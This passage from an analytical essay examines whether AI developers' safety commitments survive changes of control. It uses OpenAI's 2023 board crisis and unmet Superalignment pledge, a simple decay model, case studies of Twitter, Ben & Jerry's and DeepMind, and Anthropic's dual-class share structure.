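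More importantly, Microsoft had offered the employees a place to go together under their existing leaders, whereas researchers who leave separately may end up at competing companies. Nadella testified that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that it would have been worse for OpenAI's staff to go to competitors. An investor protecting an investment of about $13 billion would probably have done the same whatever it thought about AI risk. Without such an investor, the board might have been able to wait until the anger passed, so circumstances explain at least part of its defeat.

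The events also showed that Altman's power did not depend on his office, because even after his dismissal he helped choose the directors who would oversee the investigation of his conduct. The change of leader could not show whether a safety disposition belongs to the chief executive or the firm. Murati and Shear together ran OpenAI for less than a week, which is too short to see how either would have handled a risky release.

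### Why the staff signed

About 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, compared with less than 5% of Google's in the dispute over Project Maven. This is strong evidence that staff can overrule a board. What we can infer about their attitude to safety depends on why they signed.

Loyalty to Altman was certainly one reason employees threatened to resign. The best evidence comes from Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Pachocki and several colleagues resigned that day, and Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. These people were probably hearing more from one side than the other. McCauley testified that the directors had received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

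But a person could want Altman back without trusting him. Murati testified that he was sometimes deceptive and pitted executives against one another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She still wanted him to remain chief executive and feared that the company would fall apart.

Almost everyone also had a financial reason to sign the letter. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the offer was due to close in early December. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the sale was "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. She also understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter. Lightcap's estimate of $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although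 the holdings were surely very unequal.

Microsoft's offer also made signing safe. Siegler recounted that Scott said publicly that Microsoft would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who resigned. If the board gave in, the share sale could go ahead, and if it did not, Microsoft would provide a job on similar terms. For an employee who cared only about money, the worst outcome was to remain at a company that everyone else had left. Signing did not commit anyone to leave, because the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". By Spence's standard the signature was a very weak signal, and it grew weaker as more colleagues signed. Those who resigned on Friday took a much greater risk, and money explains their decision much less well.

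The staff gave the board's conduct as their reason. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", as quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). This complaint was at least partly sincere, since the directors had refused to explain a decision that endangered everyone's job, and WilmerHale later criticized the same process. The staff also asked for two new independent directors, which suggests that they objected to these directors rather than to oversight in general.

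There is little evidence that employees signed the letter because they found the board too cautious. The published passages do not accuse the directors of slowing research or exaggerating risks. Signing also probably did not separate safety-minded employees from the rest, because 747 of the 770 employees signed. Suppose 30% of employees, or 231 people, were safety-minded. Even if all 23 who did not sign belonged to that group, 208 of the 747 signatories, or about 28%, would have been safety-minded.

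The pending share sale and distrust of the board's process are probably enough to explain why the letter was nearly unanimous, while loyalty better explains why the revolt began so quickly. Staff could have had any of these motives whatever they thought about AI risk. The crisis therefore supports the claim that staff have an effective veto, but it doesn't show that they would use it to insist on caution.

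The letter also bears on whether OpenAI had a lasting identity. Everyone involved appealed to its mission. The directors cited it when they dismissed Altman, the staff accused them of undermining it, and Toner and the executives disagreed about whether it could justify the company's destruction. This fits Gioia et al.'s argument that members can share a label while disagreeing about what it means. Most employees evidently thought the mission required OpenAI to survive, preferably with the same people. Their description of the company as mission-driven was accurate, but an observer could not have inferred from it that they would side with the nonprofit's board.

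### The Superalignment pledge

The crisis can also test which earlier safety signals outlasted the people who lost. The clearest earlier signal was a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

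The pledge appeared to require a sacrifice, because chips used for this research were unavailable for products. In Quek's scheme, it combined an installment cost with tied hands, since OpenAI would have to keep giving up computing power and would be embarrassed if it stopped. But the wording left a lot of room for delay. A person familiar with the team's work said that nobody had told the team whether it would get an equal amount each year or most of it in the fourth year (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

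Delay would also have reduced the share of its computing power that OpenAI had to give up to keep the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, and so had promised 20. If its total tripled every year, it would have 900 units two years later, and 20 units would be only about 2% of that.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. Executives repeatedly rejected its requests for more computing power. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports the claim about company-wide work, because OpenAI said there that it anticipated contributions from many teams.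 But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than AI safety in general. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. He announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its remaining members. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that the company would make the work part of its wider research, and that Leike had urged his former colleagues to change the culture themselves.

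The pledge should have survived if it had expressed Altman's own disposition, since the crisis left him more secure, or if it had expressed a lasting trait of the firm. On the probabilities used earlier, the failure to deliver on it favours, by about 3 to 1, the explanation that the disposition left with Sutskever and the old directors over the explanation that it belonged to the firm.

One of Kahn's sources, however, said that the shortages had existed from the start. If that is right, the company was already neglecting the pledge while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were on the board. Either nobody who controlled the budget was disposed to keep the pledge, or the directors did not know what was happening. The announcement also ended by inviting job applications, so the pledge may have been partly meant to attract recruits. In that case, recruits who took it seriously would have supplied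 much of the safety disposition that outsiders attributed to the company.

Many of those people left. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left in the months after Sutskever and Leike did, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo had already quit in April, saying he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Rosie Campbell left when OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024, and testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. Schneider's model predicts this attrition when a company stops suiting some of its members.

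Until May 2024, departing employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized OpenAI. Altman said he had not known about this provision, called it embarrassing and promised to change it. While it was in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

Other kinds of caution survived at OpenAI. The company published its first Preparedness Framework a month after the crisis and created the Safety and Security Committee in the month that Leike left. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by promising rigorous testing of models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones. In a later interview that Tech Brew described, Altman said he had little affinity with much of traditional AI safety work, but that OpenAI would continue to have safety projects of some kind. The desire to spend heavily on long-term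 alignment research seems to have left with the people who held it. A willingness to test products before release remained, perhaps because Altman shared it or because customers and governments expected it.

### Inference from a single case

One case can refute a general claim, but it is weak evidence of how often something happens. After November 2023, nobody can maintain that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive guarantees that the dismissal will last, or that a prominent safety pledge guarantees the resources it mentions. But suppose an observer began by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely for how often a nonprofit board wins this kind of fight. After one defeat, Laplace's rule of succession lowers the chance that the board wins the next fight from one in two to (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three.

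A single case cannot show which of its unusual features mattered most. The board explained itself badly, employees were weeks away from selling shares, and a very rich investor was ready to hire everyone. Any of these might have been enough to defeat the board, and all three occurred at once. Separating their effects would require other conflicts in which some of these features were missing. OpenAI has also changed too much since 2023 for a second crisis to follow the same course. For example, it now employs more than ten times as many people.

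The dispute over board appointments shows that inferring a fixed disposition from the crisis is risky. In 2023 the directors considered Paul Christiano and other AI safety researchers for a seat, and Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock. In September 2026, with Altman still chief executive, the OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano a seat. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have had less influence over the choice.

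## How long a safety disposition lasts after control changes hands

OpenAI replaced most of its nonprofit's board within five days in November 2023. At most companies, the people in charge leave one at a time. A regulator who relies on a developer's caution today needs some idea of how much of that caution will remain after five or ten years of departures.

### A model of fading

The model below is an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. Let p be the chance that whoever controls a company today has a safety disposition. The people in control leave at a rate of h a year. With probability r, a successor has the same attitude to safety as the predecessor, good or bad. Otherwise the successor is drawn at random from the wider population of leaders and has the disposition with probability q, the base rate.

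If P is the chance that the disposition is present at a given moment, one replacement changes it to rP + (1 − r)q. That is a fall of (1 − r)(P − q). Since replacements arrive at rate h:

dP/dt = −h(1 − r)(P − q)

The chance after t years is therefore:

P(t) = q + (p − q)e^(−h(1 − r)t)

Suppose a series of costly signals has raised p to 0.9, q is 0.3 as in earlier examples, and h is 0.2, which means control changes every five years on average.

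| Years from now | Chance if successors inherit nothing (r = 0) | Chance if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Only the excess over the base rate fades, halving every 0.69/(h(1 − r)) years, which is about 3.5 years in the middle column and 14 years in the last.

The self-renewing board in the earlier example follows the same rule. In both versions, r was 0.6, but financial pressure lowered q from 0.75 to 0.25. Inheritance (r) determines how quickly a company approaches its long-run level, while the level depends on who chooses the successors and from what pool (q). For anyone planning twenty years ahead, q matters at least as much as r.

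### How often the people in control change

Large American companies change chief executives about once every eight years. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025 among 1,500 companies, so h was about 0.11. Chen (2026), in *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker*, recorded 64 departures at 500 companies, or about 0.13. Turnover was unusually high that year, and Spencer Stuart's total was the highest since 2010. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) found that the succession rate at S&P 500 companies outside the bottom quarter for shareholder returns rose from 7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. An h of 0.2 is therefore too high for a typical large company, and 0.12 is closer.

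The model also assumes that a chief executive is as likely to leave in the second year as in the tenth, which is roughly right. At a constant rate of 0.12 a year, about 45% of departing chief executives would have served less than five years, and Spencer Stuart found that nearly 40% had.

Directors change more slowly. ESG Dive reported that only 8.6% of directors were new in 2025. Founders can stay longer still, and for a founder with supervoting shares, h may be close to zero until a sunset clause ends the extra votes.

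### How much a successor inherits

Company databases record when a chief executive leaves but not what the successor believes, so r can only be estimated indirectly. One way is to use studies of corporate social responsibility. If part of a company's score belongs to the firm and part to its chief executive, only the firm's part passes to the successor. The shares that Wernicke and his co-authors found give an r of about 33.8/(33.8 + 29.8), or 0.53, while those from Davidson and his co-authors give 23/(23 + 59), or 0.28.

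The Stanford study of young technology companies gives a value in between. Fewer firms kept the founder's employment model once someone else was in charge. If the change of leader fully explains the difference, it multiplied the model's chance of survival by 23/57, or about 0.40.

With h at 0.12, these three values of r imply that the excess over the base rate halves in about 8 to 12 years, which is long compared with the history of any AI developer. But a willingness to delay a profitable product may be harder to pass on than a recycling programme. The estimates also come from ordinary successions, in which the same board usually stays and picks the new chief executive.

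Spencer Stuart found that 60% of the chief executives appointed in 2025 came from inside the company. An insider has had years to absorb the company's habits, though some insiders want the job because they dislike those habits. In the same group, 84% had never been a chief executive before, so an observer usually cannot check how a successor ran another company and must rely on r and q.

Comparable figures for acquisitions are scarce, partly because an acquired company usually stops receiving its own score. A constant rate also fits acquisitions badly, because an acquisition can replace the shareholders, the board and the chief executive on the same day. The chance then changes at once to rp + (1 − r)q. If p is 0.9, q is 0.3 and r is 0.4, it falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Both q and r may be lower than in an ordinary succession, since the buyer chooses the new leaders and may have bought the company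 to change it.

### What each reading implies

People who disagree about whose disposition a signal reveals will put different numbers into the formula. The turnover rates in the table below are real, and the staff rate comes from the Stanford firms, but the values of r are guesses chosen to represent each view. For boards and staff, the formula gives the expected share of safety-minded people in the group.

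| Whose disposition the signal reveals | Whose turnover matters | h | r | Excess halves in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current leaders' | Chief executives | 0.12 | 0 | 6 years |
| The board's | Directors | 0.09 | 0.6 | 19 years |
| The staff's | Employees | 0.13 | 0.5 | 11 years |
| The firm's | Chief executives | 0.12 | 0.9 | 58 years |

The staff's safety disposition would fade much sooner at a fast-growing company, because new hires would dilute it. In the earlier example of a workforce that doubled every year, the excess halved every year.

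The situational view has no row, because on that view there was never a disposition to fade.

### Twitter after October 2022

Control of Twitter changed completely when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. He immediately dismissed its chief executive and several other senior executives, and became its only director.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can compel companies to answer questions. In June 2023 it ordered Twitter, which Musk soon renamed X, to explain how it dealt with online hate. The answers covered January 24, 2022 to May 31, 2023, about seven months past the sale, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). The company disclosed that since the takeover it had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by about a third, and the safety engineers among them by 80%. It had also cut the moderators it employed directly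 by more than half and its public policy staff by almost 80%, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. IBTimes UK's *Australian Watchdog Slams Elon Musk-Owned X (Twitter) For Axing Safety Team* reported that trust and safety staff fell by 45% in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with 30% globally.

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter had shrunk from just under 8,000 people to about 1,500, a fall of roughly 80%. Trust and safety as a whole therefore seems to have lost a smaller share of its staff than the rest of the company, although the two counts may not cover the same people. The safety engineers were cut by about the same share as the company. They would have written the software that can sometimes let a smaller team do the same work.

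Headcount is also a measure of effort. Twitter was losing money before the sale, so a different owner might have made cuts too. Still, the speed of the cuts suggests that the change of owner mattered. Staff can block a decision by threatening to leave only if the owner wants them to stay, and Musk saved a salary whenever someone left. After the sale, there was also no independent board or contract through which anyone could defend the old moderation policies.

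Musk had criticized those policies before he bought the company, so he was far from a randomly chosen owner. The case is better evidence of how fast a determined buyer can act than of what usually happens after a sale.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened an ice cream shop in Vermont in 1978, and their company became known for its progressive campaigns as well as its ice cream. When they sold it in 2000, the company obtained the kind of protection that Twitter lacked. Unilever (2000) valued the purchase at $326 million, about 24 times the previous year's operating income of $13.5 million. At that price, Unilever was probably paying largely for the name, which was worth more if the campaigns continued.

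The merger agreement, an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), left Ben & Jerry's with its own board of 11. The chief executive held one seat and Unilever filled another. Seven seats went to existing directors and people they chose, and a separate company, Meadowbrook Lane, named the other two directors. Each group of directors nominated its own successors every year. Unilever was the sole shareholder, but it had to elect the nominees and could remove them only if their own group asked. In the model's terms, the parties were trying to push r for these directors close to 1.

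The agreement gave the board primary responsibility for the social mission. The board could also stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that doing so would harm the brand. But Unilever chose the chief executive, after consulting a committee of directors, and had final say over the annual business plan. The power to block marketing also didn't let the board publish something the chief executive opposed, and the later disputes were largely about statements the board wanted the company to make.

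Several of the promises had time limits, though the independent board had no end date. Ben & Jerry's would avoid large job cuts for at least two years, keep substantial operations in Vermont for at least five, and give at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for inflation and sales, to charity for ten. After ten years the payments could stop if the activities and performance of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

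Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026) says the arrangement held for two decades. *The rise, fall, and comeback of ice cream giant Ben & Jerry's* (Edmondson, 2021) describes problems during the first. Cohen and Greenfield left the board after the sale, and Unilever appointed an unsympathetic manager who concentrated on cutting costs. The quality of the ice cream declined, and the company replaced difficult long-term projects with campaigns that would please the press. The remaining directors were demoralized and did not use their powers. In 2008 Jeff Furman, who had helped the founders write their first business plan, and other directors demanded that Unilever honour the agreement. The social mission revived after a year of tense negotiations and changes in Unilever's management.

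The contract had no effect for eight years because nobody invoked it, but it was still there when somebody did. The formula leaves out this kind of recovery through a written agreement. In the model, a company that has lost its disposition regains it only by a lucky choice of successor. Furman mattered as well, since he had worked with the company from the beginning and remembered what it had promised. So did Paul Polman, Unilever's chief executive until 2018. Seven Days describes him as a champion of Ben & Jerry's approach, and the agreement worked best when Unilever's leader liked it.

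### The disputes after 2021

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Seven Days reported that several American states responded by selling hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of shares in its owner, Unilever. Until then Ben & Jerry's social mission had probably helped to sell ice cream, so Unilever could respect it out of self-interest. Now the mission was causing Unilever serious trouble with governments and investors.

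In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept the ice cream on sale there. Ben & Jerry's sued and settled, then sued again in 2024 over what it called "inappropriate muzzling" of its support for Palestinian refugees (Fortune, 2025). The chief executive, David Stever, left in March 2025. The plaintiffs say Unilever ousted him for supporting the activism, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Greenfield resigned in September 2025, writing in a letter that the merger agreement had protected the company's values "in perpetuity" but that its independence was gone (Fortune, 2025).

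In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. About a week later, new rules limited directors of Ben & Jerry's to nine years' service, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025). The limit applied to years already served, so it disqualified three directors, including Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007 and chaired it since 2018. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever.

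The agreement forbade the owner to remove independent directors but gave them terms of only one year, so a rule about who may serve another term can have the same effect as a dismissal. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), the plaintiffs call the change a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules.

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the agreement gave a complete list of the board's powers, which did not include suing on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. That right evidently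 did not extend to the seven directors who chose their own successors. Castel let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules under which they lost their seats, so they may still win on that point.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled it would replace its foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement, while Cohen called them improper (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). The existing foundation, which lost its funding after a decision in April 2025, plans to suspend operations on December 31, 2026 unless a court rules in its favour (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026).

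Magnum instead blames the conflict on what it calls Mittal's "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal, who is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation, says the companies vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. If Magnum is right, the case supports Fried and Reiter's worry about self-appointed guardians, because directors who choose their own successors can also protect a bad colleague.

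Some of the activism continues without the old board. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, who came from Unilever, told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that the company was working on refugee support in Britain and a campaign against hatred in Europe. Sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026, so customers have apparently not punished the brand for the loss of its directors, which is what Tadelis's models would predict if few customers noticed. But this activism costs the owner little, so it does not show that Ben & Jerry's would again make a decision as expensive as the one in 2021.

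### DeepMind under Google

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an account of the struggle to control the laboratory's work, Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms under which DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Google also promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board.

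Outsiders could look up the members and powers of Ben & Jerry's board. DeepMind's terms were weaker in this important respect. The company would not say who sat on its ethics board, so nobody outside could tell whether the board met or ever refused anything.

DeepMind's managers evidently thought the terms were not enough, because they spent years asking for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google saw no financial sense in giving more independence to a laboratory it had bought for more than $500 million and still subsidized. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

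Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to compete with ChatGPT. The merger made it much less clear what the promise to ban military use of DeepMind's technology covered, because DeepMind no longer had technology of its own and the combined laboratory built the models that all of Google sells.

Google dropped its wider pledge on weapons in 2025, and in 2026 it made a deal with the US military. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on an essay by Hassabis, says the deal lets the Department of War use Google's models for essentially whatever it wants, including autonomous weapons. It calls the outcome a "cautionary tale" because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that this would not happen. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner describes a campaign to stop Google from selling cloud services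 to immigration and security agencies. The campaign grew into an attempt to prevent the military deal, which failed, and Turner resigned.

Hassabis led DeepMind throughout, so h was zero if control is measured by who was chief executive, and the model predicts no fading. One explanation is that control had already passed to Google's executives in 2014, so Hassabis's views mattered only as far as Google needed to keep him. The other is that people change while in office, which is Patell and Guest's objection to models with fixed types.

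An extra term can allow for such changes. If people in control also reconsider their attitude at a rate of d a year, and each time end up safety-minded with probability q, the exponent becomes −(h(1 − r) + d)t. With h at 0.2 and r at 0.75, setting d to 0.05 shortens the half-life from 14 years to 7. An estimate based only on turnover will therefore overstate how long a disposition lasts, especially at a company whose founders never leave.

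### People, contracts and culture

The three companies lost their earlier commitments at very different speeds:

| Company and change of control | What lasted | How long | What carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, sale in 2022 | About two-thirds of trust and safety staff, but a fifth of safety engineers | Measured after seven months | The new owner's choice of whom to keep |
| Ben & Jerry's, sale in 2000 | An independent board with a social mission | 25 years, with the first eight largely wasted | A contract, the directors who invoked it and a sympathetic owner |
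| Ben & Jerry's, spin-off in 2025 | Inexpensive campaigns | A year so far | The value of the brand to its owner |
| DeepMind, sale in 2014 | Separate management | 9 years | Google's need for the laboratory's leaders and researchers |
| DeepMind, sale in 2014 | The promise about military use | About 11 years, as far as outsiders can tell | A private agreement, Hassabis and, from 2018, Google's wider pledge |

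A contract lasted longest, but it was never enough by itself. Ben & Jerry's directors had the same written powers in 2005 as in 2010 and achieved much more with them in 2010. The contract also barely covered the methods its opponents eventually used. Its drafters had foreseen an owner who dismissed directors, but apparently not one who changed the eligibility rules. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reported that corporate lawyers were asking whether the structure was built to last.

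Culture is the hardest of the three to trace. Edmondson credits Ben & Jerry's employees with spreading the company's principles through the business in the 1990s, even while the directors quarrelled about them. That probably made a revival possible in 2008. But Twitter's staff had no chance to try to stop an unsympathetic manager, and the Ben & Jerry's employees who shared the founders' values could not stop one from running the company before the revival.

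The cost of restraint seems to explain the timing better than turnover does. Unilever tolerated the independent board for two decades while its campaigns did little harm to the parent company. The serious conflict began with a decision that did a lot of harm. Google kept its promise about military use while AI had limited military value. In the earlier notation, the new owners' w may have been low but above zero, and nobody could see how low until the net cost of restraint rose. If so, the years before restraint first became expensive are weak evidence that a disposition survived the sale.

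### Why these cases may overstate the decay

A company is more likely to come up for sale when its growth has slowed, its directors disagree or it needs money, and any of these can weaken a costly commitment even without a sale. Edmondson says that Ben & Jerry's, for example, had stopped growing rapidly by 1993 and that its board then split between directors who put profit first and those who did not.

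In *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's*, Page and Katz (2012) dispute the popular legend that corporate law forced those directors to accept Unilever's offer. Page told Seven Days that the company would probably have won if shareholders had sued, though Cohen says the company's lawyers advised otherwise. If Page is right, the directors could have refused but chose not to, perhaps because of bad advice or because some of them already cared less about independence than the founders did. In that case, part of what looks like decay after 2000 may have begun earlier.

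A hypothetical example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 100 companies have a safety disposition and 20 of them will lose it because their finances are worsening, whoever owns them. Half of those 20 are sold, compared with a tenth of the other 80. Of the 18 companies sold, 10 (56%) lose the disposition, compared with 20% of all 100 companies. An observer who studied only the sales would conclude that they greatly increase the risk of losing the disposition, although in this example they have no effect.

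Journalists and scholars also write more about broken promises than about kept ones. A buyer that kept every promise would have prompted no lawsuits, leaked emails or resignation letters, so it would probably not appear in a comparison like this one.

Some selection effects instead make protections look longer-lasting than they usually are. Founders who care about a mission look for sympathetic buyers and bargain for protection, and a company with weaker founders would have obtained less. Seven Days calls the Ben & Jerry's agreement "still unprecedented", so the 25 years it lasted are a generous estimate of what a typical seller could expect, even if its collapse makes the sale look worse than it was.

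Researchers could reduce the bias by comparing companies that were sold with companies whose sale fell through for an unrelated reason, such as an objection from a competition authority. Both groups would have been for sale, so a difference in their later conduct would be better evidence of the effect of the change of control. The AI industry has had too few completed or failed sales for such a comparison.

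## Founder control, dual-class shares and Anthropic's stock market listing

A company whose founder holds most of the votes cannot be taken over unless the founder agrees. Founders who need outside capital but fear a hostile buyer or investors who want faster releases can therefore sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes. If a safety signal reveals the founders' disposition, this arrangement should make the signal a better guide to the company's future behavior, because the same people will stay in charge. Anthropic's founders obtained a version of this arrangement when they listed the company in November 2026.

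### How extra votes work

Dual-class shares give some holders more votes than others with the same financial claim on the company. Suppose a founder has 10 million shares with ten votes each, and investors have 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53%. If all other shares carry one vote, a founder with ten votes a share needs just over one-eleventh of the shares for a majority.

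The founder can still lose that majority. If the company sells another 30 million one-vote shares to pay for data centres, the founder has 100 million votes out of 220 million, or about 45%. AI developers need so much capital that they could dilute their founders within a few years. Some companies also adopt a sunset, a rule that ends the extra votes on a set date or after an event such as the founder's death.

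In 2025, 41% of companies listing in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The 2025 group included 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed. These figures come from the finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

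### Arguments for and against lasting control

The legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe in a plan that investors lack the knowledge to judge or simply disagree with. If investors had the votes, they might cancel the plan after the first bad results. Control lets the founder see it through, and if it succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

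An AI founder might think that a six-month delay will pay off because a careless rival is heading for a disaster. Investors who see only the lost sales would want to release the model. But Goshen and Hamdani were describing strategies that the founder expects to earn more than the market return, whereas a founder who would accept a permanently lower return to reduce a risk is asking investors to make a sacrifice. The same voting control protects both kinds of founder, and an outsider may not be able to tell them apart for years.

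Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel replied to defences of this kind in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that founder control might be efficient when a company lists, but argued that over time its benefits shrink and its costs grow. A founder who had the skills to build the company may not have the skills it needs 20 years later. Sumner Redstone, for example, still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

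Bebchuk and Kastiel also argued that founders have too little reason to give up control once it does harm. Suppose that ending a founder's extra votes would raise the value of a $10 billion company by 10%. A founder with a tenth of the shares would gain $100 million. If being in charge is worth $300 million to that founder, he or she will keep the extra votes, and the other shareholders will miss out on a $900 million gain. The problem gets worse as founders sell or give away their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed a sunset clause that would end the extra votes after perhaps 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

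Studies of share prices mostly find that dual-class firms lose value relative to other firms as they age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared dual-class firms with similar single-class firms. The dual-class firms were worth more at first, but the premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years of listing. *Sticking Around Too Long?*, by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, found a similar decline, and older dual-class firms also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labour productivity. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class firms with and without a sunset clause, which ends the unequal voting rights. Their valuations were similar at listing, but seven or more years later investors valued the firms without a sunset clause considerably less.

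Ritter's figures on returns fit the early part of this pattern. Dual-class technology companies that have listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. The companies in all these studies chose their own share structures rather than being assigned them at random, so confident founders with good prospects may simply have been better placed to demand extra votes.

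Share prices measure what investors expect to earn, so a founder who kept giving up profit for safety would lower them too, and a study of valuations would count that as a cost of founder control. The research is therefore a reason to doubt that a founder's business judgment stays good for decades, but it gives very little evidence about whether a founder's scruples last.

### Meta and the founder who changes course

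Extra votes can keep a founder in control of a company, but they don't guarantee that the founder will keep its policies, as Meta's history shows. Mark Zuckerberg has run the company since 2004 and holds about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, so the rate at which control changes in the previous section's fading model is close to zero. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, began paying outside fact-checkers to review posts. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended the programme in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Whichever policy was better, he chose both, and no other shareholder could have stopped the change.

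Investors can still sell their shares. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, when many investors disliked its spending on virtual worlds. Zuckerberg dismissed 11,000 employees that November but kept spending on virtual worlds. A founder with a majority of the votes can choose how much to listen to shareholders, so anyone who relies on such a company's caution depends on one person not changing his mind.

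### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides control between a group of founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
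| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, on a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' 50.1% is a fixed percentage, so issuing new shares does not dilute it, as it could with the ten-vote shares in the earlier example. According to the prospectus, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

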